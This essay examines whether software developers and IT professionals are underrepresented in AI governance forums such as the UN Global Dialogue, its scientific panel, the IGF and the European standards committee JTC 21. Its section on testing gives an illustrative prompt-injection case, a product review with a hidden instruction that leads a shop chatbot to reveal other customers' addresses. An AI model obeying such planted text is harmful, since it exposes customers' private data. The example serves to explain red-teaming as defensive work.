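# Software developers and IT professionals in AI governance and AI red-teaming

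## Who IT professionals are, where AI rules are discussed, and what red-teaming is

AI governance covers the laws, technical standards, voluntary promises and international talks through which governments and others try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it depends on practical computer work. A regulator who wants to know whether a model will help a stranger write malware needs someone to test it, and a legal duty to record what a system did has little effect until someone writes the logging code. Software developers, system administrators, security engineers and testers do this work, but as a group they are rarely present when governments discuss AI internationally. How much their absence matters depends partly on the body, because some bodies only hold discussions, while others write texts that a company selling AI in Europe will soon find hard to ignore.

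### Engineers and the people mistaken for them

An IT professional, or "engineer" for short, is someone whose job is to build, run or secure software and computer systems, whatever their degree or employer. A bank's database administrator is an IT professional, and so is a freelancer who tests websites for weaknesses. An AI researcher's job is to produce new knowledge about AI, usually at a university or in a laboratory. The two jobs can overlap inside the large AI companies, where one person may keep a computing cluster running and co-write a paper in the same month, but elsewhere the distinction is fairly clear. Many engineers who work with AI have never trained a large model. They connect somebody else's model to a payroll system or an online shop, and deal with what goes wrong.

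Technology executives run companies and answer to boards and investors. Company lobbyists seek rules that suit the firm that pays them. Both may once have written code, and both may draw on their engineers' knowledge when they brief a minister, but they choose which parts of that knowledge to pass on.

The G7 summit at Évian, France, in June 2026 shows the difference. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a working lunch at which heads of government discussed regulation, networks and AI infrastructure with technology business leaders. France had invited executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Mistral AI, among others. The summit's AI agenda also included sharing information about incidents. An executive can promise a president that the company will report serious incidents, but the engineer who configured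 the company's logging knows whether the logs hold enough detail to reconstruct an incident afterwards, and might be less reassuring. The executive also speaks for one firm that sells AI, whereas many IT professionals work for organisations that only buy it.

A professor may have no product to defend, but a good deal of what practitioners know never becomes research. It stays in bug reports, support tickets and the internal reviews that companies write after an outage. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI with the journalist Maria Ressa. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel, its assessments synthesise and analyse existing research, which Bengio can discuss with authority. Practitioners' knowledge could still reach the panel, because it may consult outside experts informally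 and its members' backgrounds include the private sector and the technical community. Tanner and colleagues record that participants in a policy discussion of the summer's summits generally wanted more data from real-world deployment, and engineers produce that kind of information every working day.

A hypothetical developer in Nairobi, with no company, university or association behind her, maintains an open-source library, a package of code that anyone may read, change and build into their own products. Her library connects language models to databases. When a customer types "where is my parcel?", it helps the model turn the question into a database query and then returns the result. She reviews changes that other programmers propose, answers complaints and publishes new versions, and companies she has never heard of may depend on her code. She is an IT professional, but a forum that hears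 only from professors, executives and company representatives would leave out people in her position.

### Forums that discuss

An AI governance forum is a standing body or recurring meeting where governments and others discuss or set rules for AI. Most of the well-known forums only discuss rules.

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, and it first met in Geneva in July 2026. All 193 member states may take part, alongside non-state participants whom the UN sorts into stakeholder groups such as the private sector, civil society, academia and the technical community. In UN usage, the technical community means the bodies that run and standardise the internet, and people disagree about whether it includes AI developers. The Dialogue cannot make binding rules. The United Nations' *FAQ* describes it as "not a negotiating forum", and each session ends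 with a summary of the two co-chairs' own observations. One of the General Assembly's seven themes for the Dialogue is open-source software, open data and open AI models, which covers the Nairobi maintainer's work.

A second session follows in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from the Center on International Cooperation, says the session's co-chairs should by then be working towards common understandings on priority areas. Such understandings would go further than Geneva did but still create no rules. Later sessions are less certain. The UN calls the Dialogue an annual mechanism, but participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues pointed out that the General Assembly has so far mandated only one more session.

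The same UN resolution set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose forty members write an annual report for the Dialogue. The United Nations says the panel will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy. In their first report, the panel's co-chairs declined even to recommend policies, arguing that this would politicise the evidence.

The AI summits are a separate series, which Britain, South Korea, France and India have hosted in turn. Heads of government and chief executives attend, and the summits end in declarations. In New Delhi in February 2026, 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed a nonbinding declaration, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The computer scientist Stuart Russell called the commitments "not completely inconsequential"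 and urged countries to build binding ones on top of them, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*. The next summit is in Geneva in 2027.

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) is older than any of these. The UN Secretary-General convenes it for dialogue on internet issues, which now regularly include AI. It operated under temporary mandates from 2005 until December 2025, when the General Assembly made it permanent, according to CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*. Becoming permanent gave it no new authority. BTW Media's *A permanent IGF is still a forum* compares it to a library, which does not gain the power to license publishers by becoming permanent.

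### Bodies whose texts reach the law

Text without legal force can still end up in binding law. The clearest example is the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) from the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries (Kenya is not one of them). The recommendation is a political commitment, so governments that adhere to it should do their best to carry it out, but no court can make them. It defines an "AI system", and OECD members revised that definition in 2023. The OECD (2024) reported that the updated definition had been adopted by both the European Union's AI Act, which binds companies directly, and the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which binds the states that ratify it. Such a definition helps to decide which software a law covers, so the people who drafted it influenced the scope of binding law.

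The same document defines "AI actors" as the people and organisations with an active role in the life of an AI system, from design and data collection through testing and operation to retirement. Engineers carry out most of those phases, and the Nairobi maintainer is arguably an AI actor too. The adhering governments call on AI actors to keep systems traceable and to manage risk at each phase, according to their roles.

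Technical standards, which are agreed and often voluntary specifications that laws and contracts may refer to, are a second route into law. Two international standards organisations, ISO and IEC, jointly run the committee for AI standards, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. Its standards are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a customer requires them. Rule-makers follow the committee's work, and ISO lists the European Commission, the OECD and UNESCO among the organisations in formal liaison with it.

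In Europe, standards are tied much more closely to legislation. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, have a joint AI committee called JTC 21, which writes standards to support the AI Act. The first, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), the standard specifies a quality management system for organisations that provide AI and gives them a clearer way to show they meet Article 17 of the Act. That article applies to providers of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes AI for hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

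Such a standard gains legal effect only when the European Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The Commission first checks that the finished text accurately reflects the Act, according to its *General FAQ*. Once cited, the standard confers a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities treat a company that follows it as meeting the legal requirements it covers, unless they can show otherwise. A company may choose a different method but must then justify it itself. EN 18286 reached this stage on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

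The duties that the standard supports do not apply yet. In 2026 the EU deferred the high-risk obligations by 16 months, to December 2027 at the earliest, partly because technical committees were late in preparing standards, a delay it cited in the recitals of the amending law. JTC 21 therefore matters more to the maintainer in Nairobi than any summit does. A European firm that builds her library into a hiring tool will have to document how it controls its software, and the wording of EN 18286 may well shape what the firm asks of her.

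### Evaluation, penetration testing and red-teaming

"Testing" and "red-teaming" an AI system are different things, but officials and companies often use the words interchangeably. Suppose an online furniture shop puts a customer-service chatbot on its website. A large AI company supplies the language model, and the Nairobi library connects it to the shop's order database.

A model evaluation measures how a model performs on a set of tasks that the testers fix in advance and score by the same method each time. The shop's developers might write 500 customer questions with agreed answers and put them all to the chatbot. If 470 replies are right, the score is 94%, and the developers can repeat the test when the supplier changes the model. They could also test the model alone, without the database, but they would then miss any fault in the connection between the two. Evaluations are most useful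 for comparing versions and products, but the score covers only the questions somebody thought to include.

A penetration test is an authorised, time-limited attempt to break into a computer system, followed by a report of the weaknesses found. Here the shop hires a security firm for two weeks and agrees in writing which machines the testers may attack. The testers probe the web server, the login page and the database. They might find that the database still accepts its default password, or that a visitor can see a stranger's order by changing one digit of the order number in a web address. They might never use the chatbot. Without the written permission, the same acts would be a crime in many countries.

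Red-teaming means testing a system by acting as an adversary or a careless user would, to find failures before others do. One tester might pose as a customer and try to talk a shop's chatbot into a refund the shop does not owe. Another might post a product review containing a hidden instruction to reveal other customers' addresses, then ask the chatbot to summarise the reviews. Security engineers call this prompt injection, where the model treats text it should only read as a command. A tester playing a careless user might be a tired parent who asks whether a cot with one bolt missing will be all right for tonight, to see whether the chatbot says yes. Testers have no set list of correct answers to check against, and they follow up whatever looks promising. One successful attempt proves that a failure is possible but gives little evidence of how often real customers will run into it, and a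 hundred unsuccessful attempts do not prove the chatbot safe.

People use these terms more loosely than these definitions suggest. In cybersecurity, where the term is older, a "red team" is a group that imitates a real attacker against a whole organisation, often without warning the staff who defend it. AI companies use the term for anything from a few days of hostile conversations with a model to automated attacks by other models. When a company's product is described as "red-teamed", it is worth finding out what the testers did, which parts of the system they tested, and for how long.

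The methods also overlap. Suppose the buried instruction works because the library lets the model search every customer's records instead of only those of the logged-in customer. The red-teamers have then used a conversation to find an ordinary access-control flaw, the kind penetration testers look for. The shop's developers can turn the trick into twenty fixed prompts and add them to their evaluation to catch the flaw if it returns. They can also patch their own copy of the library. But every other product that uses the library stays exposed until its maintainer in Nairobi, who took no part in any of the tests, learns of the problem.

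## Whether engineers are underrepresented, and by what measure

Calling engineers underrepresented in a forum means comparing two shares: their share of the people in the forum, and their share of some wider population that the forum ought to reflect. Dividing the first by the second gives a ratio. If a forum has N members, of whom n are engineers, and the wider population has P people, of whom p are engineers, then:

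R = (n ÷ N) / (p ÷ P)

R is engineers' share of a group divided by their share of a reference population. An R of 1 means engineers are represented proportionately, below 1 they are underrepresented, and above 1 they are overrepresented. If engineers make up a tenth of a committee and a fifth of the population, R is 0.5. The difficulty is choosing the reference population, because for engineers that choice can change the result from underrepresentation to overrepresentation.

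### A quarter of a seat

If the forty seats on the UN's scientific panel on AI were allotted by share of world population, software developers would get 0.24 of a seat. SlashData's *Global Developer Population* (2025) estimates that there are 48.4 million developers, up from 47.2 million at the start of 2025, which is 0.59% of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people. The estimate combines employment statistics and activity on GitHub and Stack Overflow with SlashData's own surveys of more than 10,000 developers at a time.

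A proportional share of the UN's forty seats would be about a quarter of one developer, so R is 0 with no developers and 4.2 with one. If the UN had drawn the members in a fair lottery of everyone alive, it would have ended up with no developers nearly four times in five.

Estimates of the number of developers vary widely. *There are 47 Million Developers in the World* (Bilic Arar, 2025) reports that 36.5 million of the people SlashData counted at the start of 2025 were professionals and the rest were amateurs. *Developer Ecosystem*, from the programming-tools company JetBrains, puts the number of professionals at 19.6 million in 2024. Neither firm tried to count all IT professionals. The Nairobi maintainer might count as a professional or an amateur, depending on whether anyone pays her for the library. These differences don't change the verdict much, because even if there were twice as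 many IT professionals in the world as SlashData counted developers, their fair share of the panel would still be less than half a seat.

Changing the reference population matters far more. Suppose the panel ought to reflect the AI workforce, meaning everyone whose job is to build, run, test or study AI systems. That group is hard to count because its boundaries are vague. It may or may not include people who label training data, or a bank's programmer who spends one afternoon a week connecting a language model to the mortgage software. The last three rows of this table therefore assume a share for engineers instead of measuring one.

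| Reference population | Engineers' share | Proportionate share of 40 seats | R if one member is an engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity, with 48.4 million developers | 0.59% | 0.24 | 4.2 |
| Humanity, with 36.5 million professional developers | 0.45% | 0.18 | 5.6 |
| Humanity, with 19.6 million professional developers | 0.24% | 0.10 | 10.5 |
| AI workforce, if 10% are engineers | 10% | 4 | 0.25 |
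| AI workforce, if 25% are engineers | 25% | 10 | 0.10 |
| AI workforce, if 50% are engineers | 50% | 20 | 0.05 |

Even the lowest assumed share reverses the result. If one-tenth of the workforce were engineers, a random draw of forty people would include no engineers less than 2% of the time. The true share is probably higher, because much of the work on AI products is ordinary software work, but the conclusion doesn't depend on that.

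The right population to compare engineers against depends on what the seat is for. If everyone who will live under AI rules should have an equal say in them, the comparison is with all of humanity, and engineers have a much weaker claim to more seats than farmers or nurses do. If the forum needs to know how AI systems fail in use, the comparison is with the people who work on those systems. This second reason favors engineers more, but it isn't really an argument for proportional representation. A panel that needs to understand what happens when a chatbot is connected to a customer database may need two or three people who have built such a system, and adding many more would help little.

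### Resembling engineers and acting for them

The ratio R also leaves out what the people in the seats do. It measures only what the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), called descriptive representation. This means that representatives resemble the people they stand for, as when a parliament has the same proportion of women as the country. Pitkin distinguished this from substantive representation, in which representatives act in those people's interests and respond to their wishes.

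A delegate who shares engineers' background does not necessarily represent their interests, and someone without that background can. A developer whose employer sends her to a standards committee resembles the Nairobi maintainer in her training and daily work, but she may spend the meeting protecting her employer's product from a costly requirement. A lawyer who has never written code might show the same draft to a few dozen open-source maintainers, raise their objections at the meeting and tell them afterwards which ones the committee accepted. The lawyer would do more for the maintainer than the developer did, but would add nothing to R.

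Having engineers as members of a forum still has some value of its own. Other members can only relay concerns they have been told about, and much of what engineers know comes up unprompted, when someone who has run such a system reads a draft clause and sees that it can't work. An intermediary who doesn't know the system may not think to ask. A forum without engineers might still serve them well, but only if its members regularly consult them, and a membership list doesn't show whether they do.

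### The forty members of the UN panel

The UN's *Panel Members* page gives each member a biography of a few dozen words, which is enough for a rough count. Judging by the main current post named in each biography, 26 of the forty members work at universities and seven at companies. Counting everyone with a university post, even a secondary one, raises the 26 to 30, or three-quarters of the panel. The four added members include the co-chair Maria Ressa, who also teaches at Columbia University, and Silvio Savarese, who is chief scientist at the software company Salesforce and a professor at Stanford.

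Most of the company members lead research, including the head of a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, a research director at Meta and the head of AI research at Google DeepMind. Two come from smaller firms. The seven people outside both groups include Ressa and the chief AI officer of a health organisation, as well as a research director at CSIRO (Australia's national science agency) and two members whose biographies list no current post.

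A panel member counts here as a working IT professional if their biography describes their present job as building, running or securing software. Nobody meets that test, though a few come close. Jian Wang founded Alibaba Cloud, one of the largest commercial computing platforms in the world, and was its architect, but he now directs a research laboratory. Leslie Teo heads AI products at AI Singapore, where he leads work on SEA-LION, an open-source language model for Southeast Asia. The UN calls Tegawendé Bissyandé "an engineer", but he is a professor at the University of Luxembourg.

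Under the strict rule, engineers hold none of the seats, so R is 0 whatever the reference population. Counting Wang and Teo as engineers would raise that share to 5%. This is more than eight times engineers' share of humanity, but a fifth of their share of an AI workforce that is one-quarter engineers.

Short biographies leave out early careers, and some of the computer science professors probably spent years writing software for a living. The UN also doesn't say which members it counts under the private sector or the technical community. Professors are the obvious recruits for a panel that synthesises existing research, so although the panel's composition is good evidence that it includes no practising engineers, it is weaker evidence that somebody overlooked them.

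### Attendance in Geneva and Lillestrøm

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is much larger than the panel, but published attendance figures for its first session, in July 2026, differ. *Governing AI Together* (2026), by the Global Network Initiative, a coalition that works on human rights and technology, mentions "some 2,200 participants" and more than 100 countries. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026), which reports on the co-chairs' own summary, gives more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 stakeholder organisations. *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), by the German political foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, gives the highest figure, around 4,000 people from more than 170 countries. The figures may differ in how they count online participants, side events or people who registered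 but did not attend, but none of the three sources explains its number. The co-chairs' figure comes from the source closest to the organisers.

For assessing whether engineers were underrepresented, the missing breakdown of attendees matters more than the disputed total. CADE lists the kinds of organisation that attended, including industry, academia and the technical community, but gives no number for any of them. If developers had attended in proportion to their share of the world's population, there would have been 13 among 2,200 attendees or 24 among 4,000. It would be surprising if an AI meeting of that size had fewer. Matching their share of the AI workforce would require hundreds, and the published figures don't show whether that many attended.

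A smaller meeting at the Palais des Nations on 8 July, the day after the Dialogue closed, did publish a breakdown of its participants. Of the 180, the Global Network Initiative counted 70 from civil society, 39 from standards bodies and foundations, 24 academics, 19 government representatives, 17 from industry and 11 from think tanks. The organisers sorted people by type of organisation, as such meetings usually do, which leaves no obvious category for someone without one. The categories do not record occupation, so a developer could have attended under almost any of them.

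The Internet Governance Forum publishes much fuller figures, but they are inconsistent. Its 2025 meeting, in Lillestrøm, Norway, drew 3,435 people in person and more than 6,000 online. *IGF 2025 Participation and Programme Statistics* (2025) puts the technical community at 10% of participants in its text but 15% in a chart on the same page, and the other groups' shares also differ between the two.

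| Group | Share in the text | Share in the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 35% | 27% |
| Civil society | 34% | 32% |
| Private sector | 14% | 19% |
| Technical community | 10% | 15% |
| Intergovernmental organisations | 6% | 6% |
| Press and media | 1% | 1% |

The organisers don't explain the difference. On either figure the technical community looks well represented, and its number of participants rose 8% from the year before. Dividing even the lower share by developers' 0.59% of humanity would give an R of about 17, which would mean very little because the technical community and developers are different groups. The UN uses "technical community" for internet bodies such as domain-name registries, which send policy staff as well as engineers. A programmer from a software company would more naturally register under the private sector.

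In the second-to-last session in Lillestrøm, participants were asked what had gone well and badly. Digital Watch's *Taking Stock* (2025) records a comment from Vinicius Fortuna, a software engineer at Jigsaw, a part of Google, who said he was "kind of surprised to not see other engineers here" and that he had met mostly lawyers and policy people. Digital Watch filed the remark under technical community participation, a category that doesn't separate people who write software for a living from people who work for internet bodies. A forum can have many of the latter and very few software engineers. Still, the remark was one person's impression of a crowd of thousands, and other participants in the session complained that the lack of name tags had made it hard to identify people.

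The Forum could test his impression fairly easily, since it already counts one occupation. It reports that about 4% of registered participants were members of parliament, from 39 countries.

### Engineers and AI policy at work

The trend inside companies is easier to follow, at least for security staff. ISACA, a professional association for people in IT audit, security and governance, has surveyed them each year since 2024 on whether they help write their employer's AI policy. In the first survey, *Nearly Half of Companies Exclude Cybersecurity Teams* (ISACA, 2024), 35% said they or their team did, while 45% had no part in developing, adopting or implementing AI systems. The share involved in policy rose to 47% the next year (ISACA, 2025) and to 56% in the latest survey, described in Hinton's *Adopted, Not Rehearsed* (2026).

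| Year | Helped write AI policy | Helped adopt or implement AI | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 35% | 29% | more than 1,800 |
| 2025 | 47% | 40% | more than 3,800 |
| 2026 | 56% | 51% | more than 1,800 |

The larger 2025 sample size comes from ISACA's *State of Cybersecurity 2025-2026* (2025). Some coverage of the 2026 edition gives a higher figure for policy work. The 60% in *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* (Mascellino, 2026) covers only the 494 European respondents.

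With samples this large, chance would move a result by only two or three percentage points, so the 21-point rise in two years is probably real for the kind of people ISACA reaches. They may not be typical, because ISACA sells a credential in managing AI security and people interested in the subject are more likely to fill in its questionnaire. The phrase "they or their team" also lets someone say yes because a colleague attended one meeting, and helping with a policy might mean drafting it or correcting one paragraph.

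The survey doesn't yield an R either, because it measures how many security teams had some part in the work, not what share of the policy's authors they were. Having a say in one company's rules also doesn't get anyone into international forums such as those in Geneva. But the survey does make it less convincing to explain engineers' absence from the forums by a lack of interest in policy or aptitude for it. More than half of the respondents say they already do a kind of policy work, and employers that excluded them in 2024 have apparently begun to involve them since.

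### Company engineers on the European standards committee

One objection to the claim that engineers are underrepresented is that those from large companies already have too much influence over AI rules. This objection is strongest for JTC 21, because the committee's standards can acquire legal effect under the AI Act. *Bias baked in* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying in Brussels, describes the European bodies that set AI standards as heavily skewed towards the technology industry. The accompanying press release, *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025), describes big technology companies as "in the driving seat".

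The main evidence is the group's headcount of 143 committee members, which found that 55% represented companies or consultancies (Kroet, 2025, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*). Another account of the findings, *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*, adds that 23 members (16%) came from academia and 13 (9%) from civil society.

Corporate Europe Observatory had to piece this information together from outside JTC 21. In questions to the European Commission before publishing, it said that JTC 21 had no public minutes or list of participants. The Commission replied in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that transparency is a key principle for standards organisations and part of a code of conduct that participants must respect. The group wasn't satisfied, and its later complaint against the Commission led to an inquiry by the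 European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions.

Even if the headcount is right, it classifies people by who sends them, while the objection is about their occupation. The 55% comes to about 79 people, who could be any mixture of engineers, lawyers, product managers and full-time standards specialists. If only a quarter of them were working engineers, that would be about 20 people, or 14% of the committee. R would then be around 24 relative to humanity but a little under 0.6 relative to an AI workforce that is one-quarter engineers, before adding any engineers among the academics and other members. So even in this forum, where companies are strongest, engineers may be over- or underrepresented depending on the reference population and on the number of engineers on the committee, which nobody has published.

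The headcount does support a narrower complaint about employers. Companies and consultancies hold more than half of the places, and any engineers they send have an employer's interests to look after. In Pitkin's terms, they may resemble other engineers without acting for them. Twenty engineers from large software companies would do little for a bank's system administrator who has to run those companies' products, and perhaps less for the maintainer in Nairobi, whose library the companies might use without paying. A committee can have a surplus of engineers from a few large employers and none from the organisations that buy AI or maintain open-source code.

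### Whether other groups are more excluded

Others argue that engineers are the wrong group to worry about. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes the exclusion of civil society, academics and people from poorer countries. The February 2026 summit in New Delhi included these groups more than earlier summits had, through working groups, accredited side events and sessions in the main programme. But civil society was not allowed in on the day the prime minister spoke to heads of state and senior executives. The article describes a "participation paradox", in which organisers invite civil society to speak on panels but leave it out when they set the agenda and make decisions.

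All four writers work for the Global Network Initiative or a research centre at an Indian law university, so they belong to the groups they describe and have both first-hand knowledge and a stake in the answer. Civil society organisations made a similar request after the UN Dialogue. The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* praises the co-chairs for bringing in diverse stakeholders and asks for a more inclusive second session.

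Measured by attendance, the exclusion of civil society and academics varies widely by forum. Civil society supplied about a third of participants at the Internet Governance Forum, and academics hold most of the seats on the UN panel, but both are small minorities on JTC 21. Hickok and colleagues are mainly concerned with influence, however, which attendance figures don't measure. In New Delhi, being in the building evidently gave participants less influence than being in the hall for the prime minister's speech. An engineer who won a place at the next summit might also have little influence there.

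The claim about poorer countries is the easiest to test, because their populations are known. Over 70% of participants at the 2025 Internet Governance Forum came from developed countries. Africa has roughly 19% of the world's people and supplied 10% of participants according to the text of the Forum's statistics, or 14% according to its chart, which gives an R of between 0.5 and 0.7. The Asia-Pacific region has well over half of the world's people and supplied 11% or 16% of participants, for an R below 0.3. This is partly because the meeting was in Norway, and Norwegians were the largest national group both in person and online. Relative to world population, people from Asia and Africa were underrepresented at the Forum, and developers may well not have been.

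The UN panel looks different because the UN sought members from every region. Eight of its forty members (20%) are nationals of African countries, which is about Africa's share of the world's population. However, at least four of those eight have their main posts at universities in Europe or North America. An African national who is a professor at Princeton doesn't share the daily working conditions of an engineer who has to keep a service running through power cuts in Nairobi.

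The rival claims about who is underrepresented all apply to an engineer who maintains software in a poorer country and has no organisation to send her. A forum could correct its regional balance by inviting a Kenyan professor, or its occupational balance by inviting a programmer from Google, without coming any closer to inviting her.

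## Why engineers are absent from the forums

An engineer may be missing from a forum because the organisers refused her or made attendance too expensive. Or she may never have tried to come, perhaps because she hadn't heard of the meeting, thought policy was somebody else's job, or had an employer who preferred to send someone else. These causes need different remedies. A forum can change an admission rule fairly quickly, but the change won't bring in people who were never going to apply.

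Organisers publish their admission rules, so anyone can check whom they exclude. It is harder to establish why engineers choose to stay away. Most of the research on this concerns engineers at college or at work, not engineers deciding whether to attend a forum in Geneva.

### Registering for the UN Dialogue

The United Nations accepted registrations for the first session of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, only through its online platform. Applicants had to choose one of four categories ("Government, Private Sector, Academia, and Others"), upload a passport or national identity card, and show that an organisation was sending them. Governments did this with a diplomatic note listing their delegation, while NGOs, universities and companies needed a nomination letter on official letterhead, signed by the head of the organisation or by the relevant department. The organisers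 reviewed every request before confirming it.

People without an organisation could not register because they could not provide the required letter. The UN's registration page stated that "individual participation without formal organizational affiliation is not permitted", and CADE's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* repeated the warning. The UN's welcome text invited the technical community by name, but the four registration categories and the list of required documents did not include it. An internet registry, for example, presumably had to register as a company or under "Others".

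The UN gave no reason for the rule. A letterhead makes somebody answerable for each visitor, which is useful when heads of state are speaking in the building. The rule probably had nothing to do with engineers, as it excluded anyone without an affiliation. But it is a particular problem for open-source software, because people can maintain widely used code for years without the backing of any organisation.

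Most engineers do have an employer, and the rule lets each company choose who speaks for it. A bank's system administrator could have attended if someone senior at the bank had signed a letter. She would have had to persuade a manager that two days of UN discussion were worth the bank's time, and the manager might reasonably have sent someone from regulatory affairs instead. When the UN invited outside groups to co-chair the thematic discussions, a more prominent role, it asked for applications from a "senior representative or equivalent".

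The UN can admit individuals when it chooses to. The forty members of the scientific panel serve in a personal capacity and came from an open call that drew more than 2,600 candidates, according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies.

### From Nairobi to Geneva

The Nairobi maintainer has a passport but no nomination letter. She could register a one-person company and nominate herself, though the organisers might not accept that. She could also ask a Kenyan NGO, or a firm that uses her library, to nominate her. She would then represent that organisation in Geneva, and it might want to influence what she says.

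The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Global Majority AI Fellowship* could have solved several of her problems at once. It covered flights, airport transfers and up to three nights in Geneva, and the foundation also arranged registration and accreditation. The foundation sought people living in countries that receive development aid, such as Kenya, and listed "technologists" among them. She would have had to apply both to the foundation and to the UN's own call for participation support, with a CV and up to 300 words on the biggest challenge in AI governance. But the fellowship was meant for civil society experts. The foundation expected fellows to post about the Dialogue on social media and offered them a chance to speak on issues relevant to the global green movement. Maintaining a database library is not an obvious fit, although she might have been able to make the case in her application.

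Kenyans need a visa to enter Switzerland, and one who registered for the UN meeting on the last day could have been too late to apply. CADE gave 25 June as the registration deadline for the meeting, which began on 6 July. Switzerland is in the Schengen area, where travellers must normally apply for a visa at least 15 days before they leave. Someone flying out on 5 July therefore had to apply by 20 June, five days before registration closed.

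Five civil society coalitions asked the UN secretariat for logistical help with visas, especially for people from poorer countries, in a joint report on the session that the Global Network Initiative published. They did not say how many people had missed the session because they lacked a visa. The second session, in New York, will require a US visa instead, and the United Nations has yet to publish its registration requirements.

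No fellowship on offer compensated the maintainer for her time. The Dialogue met on a Monday and Tuesday, so she would have travelled on Sunday and returned on Wednesday, losing three working days in addition to the hours she spent on applications. Bug reports for the library would have piled up while she was away. If she lives on freelance contracts, she would also have lost three days' income, whereas a technology company's policy manager attends the same sessions on salary.

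### Writing instead of attending

The maintainer could have sent her views in writing, without a letterhead, visa or plane ticket. Before the session, the UN opened an online portal to governments, organisations and individuals, and received 1,532 submissions. Open-source software was one of the themes it wanted comments on. *UN AI Governance*, Global Partners Digital's guide for civil society, rates the Dialogue "partly open" and recommends written submissions for organisations that can't attend.

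She did need to know about the portal before it closed on 30 April. That was two months before the scientific panel published its first report, so nobody could use a submission to correct the panel's account of how AI systems work in practice. She would also have had little idea what became of her submission. One person spending ten minutes on each submission would need more than six working weeks to read them all. The ITU reported the results mainly as a ranking of priorities, in which governments put capacity-building first and most other groups put safety first. Such a ranking can't convey a practical suggestion like "a library that connects a model to a database should, by default, refuse to search other customers' records".

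People who did attend had similar doubts. Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance*, which covers the smaller meeting held the day after the Dialogue, records that participants wanted to know how the UN chose contributors and used their submissions. Several civil society organisations described some of the consultations as "more monologue than dialogue".

Organisers can also overlook people without meaning to, and this is hard to correct when few people notice. At that meeting one of the Dialogue's co-chairs, Ambassador Egriselda López of El Salvador, acknowledged that indigenous peoples, environmental groups and women's groups had been missing and urged participants to bring them in next time, but she did not mention engineers. One discussion group said that developers should sit alongside policymakers, but it was talking about ethical and rights-based AI, and the report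 gives no further detail.

### The quarrel over the technical community

UN documents often mention the technical community, so engineers might seem to have a place in the forums already. Internet organisations have fought hard to keep the technical community's place, and the history of that dispute shows whom they meant by the term.

The World Summit on the Information Society, a UN conference held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005, settled who should have a say in running the internet. Its final text, the Tunis Agenda, assigned roles to states, the private sector, civil society and two kinds of international organisation. It also acknowledged the contribution of the academic and technical communities "within those stakeholder groups", wording that governments had already put into a draft, WSIS's *Internet Governance (Sections 1-4)* (2005). Technical people were therefore recognised, but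 as contributors spread across the other groups. Ten years later, governments reviewing the summit listed the technical and academic communities beside the private sector and civil society.

In June 2023, during preparations for the Global Digital Compact, Amandeep Gill, then the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology, described a simpler "tripartite" model made up of governments, the private sector and civil society. He placed the technical community and academia inside civil society. UN members adopted the Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, the following year, and it led to the AI Dialogue.

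The heads of three internet bodies objected that August. ICANN coordinates the domain-name system, while APNIC and ARIN distribute internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region and North America. In *The Global Digital Compact*, Costerton, Wilson and Curran wrote that the technical community "is not part of civil society and it has never been". Their main argument was that their organisations keep a single worldwide network working every day, whereas civil society groups have a separate role. Officials who confuse the two may fail to consult the people who know what a proposed rule would break.

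Their reading of past UN texts is stronger for 2015 than for 2005. The 2005 Tunis wording contradicts Gill because it spreads technical people across several groups instead of putting them all in civil society, but it doesn't make them a separate group.

Institutional rivalry also played a part. Mark Datysgeld, a member of an ICANN policy council, argued in CircleID's *What ICANN’s Strong Stance on the UN’s Global Digital Compact Says About* that ICANN had good reason to react strongly because a historic rival was publicly challenging how it defines its work. He added that ICANN sometimes lets political motives override technical considerations. An organisation can defend the technical community's place in a forum without giving its engineers much say in what it does there.

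The organisations that run the .uk, .au, .ca and .nz domains then formed an alliance, which became the Technical Community Coalition for Multistakeholderism, according to Nominet's *Growing technical coalition raises concerns about UN Global Digital Compact process* (2024). In 2024 nineteen internet organisations signed a statement complaining that the UN held consultations at times that didn't suit people worldwide and never made clear how their comments had affected the drafts. By then the negotiators had begun to list the technical community separately again. Datysgeld's *Decoding Internet Governance Stakeholders, Part 1* (CircleID, 2024) credits much of this change to the 2023 objection.

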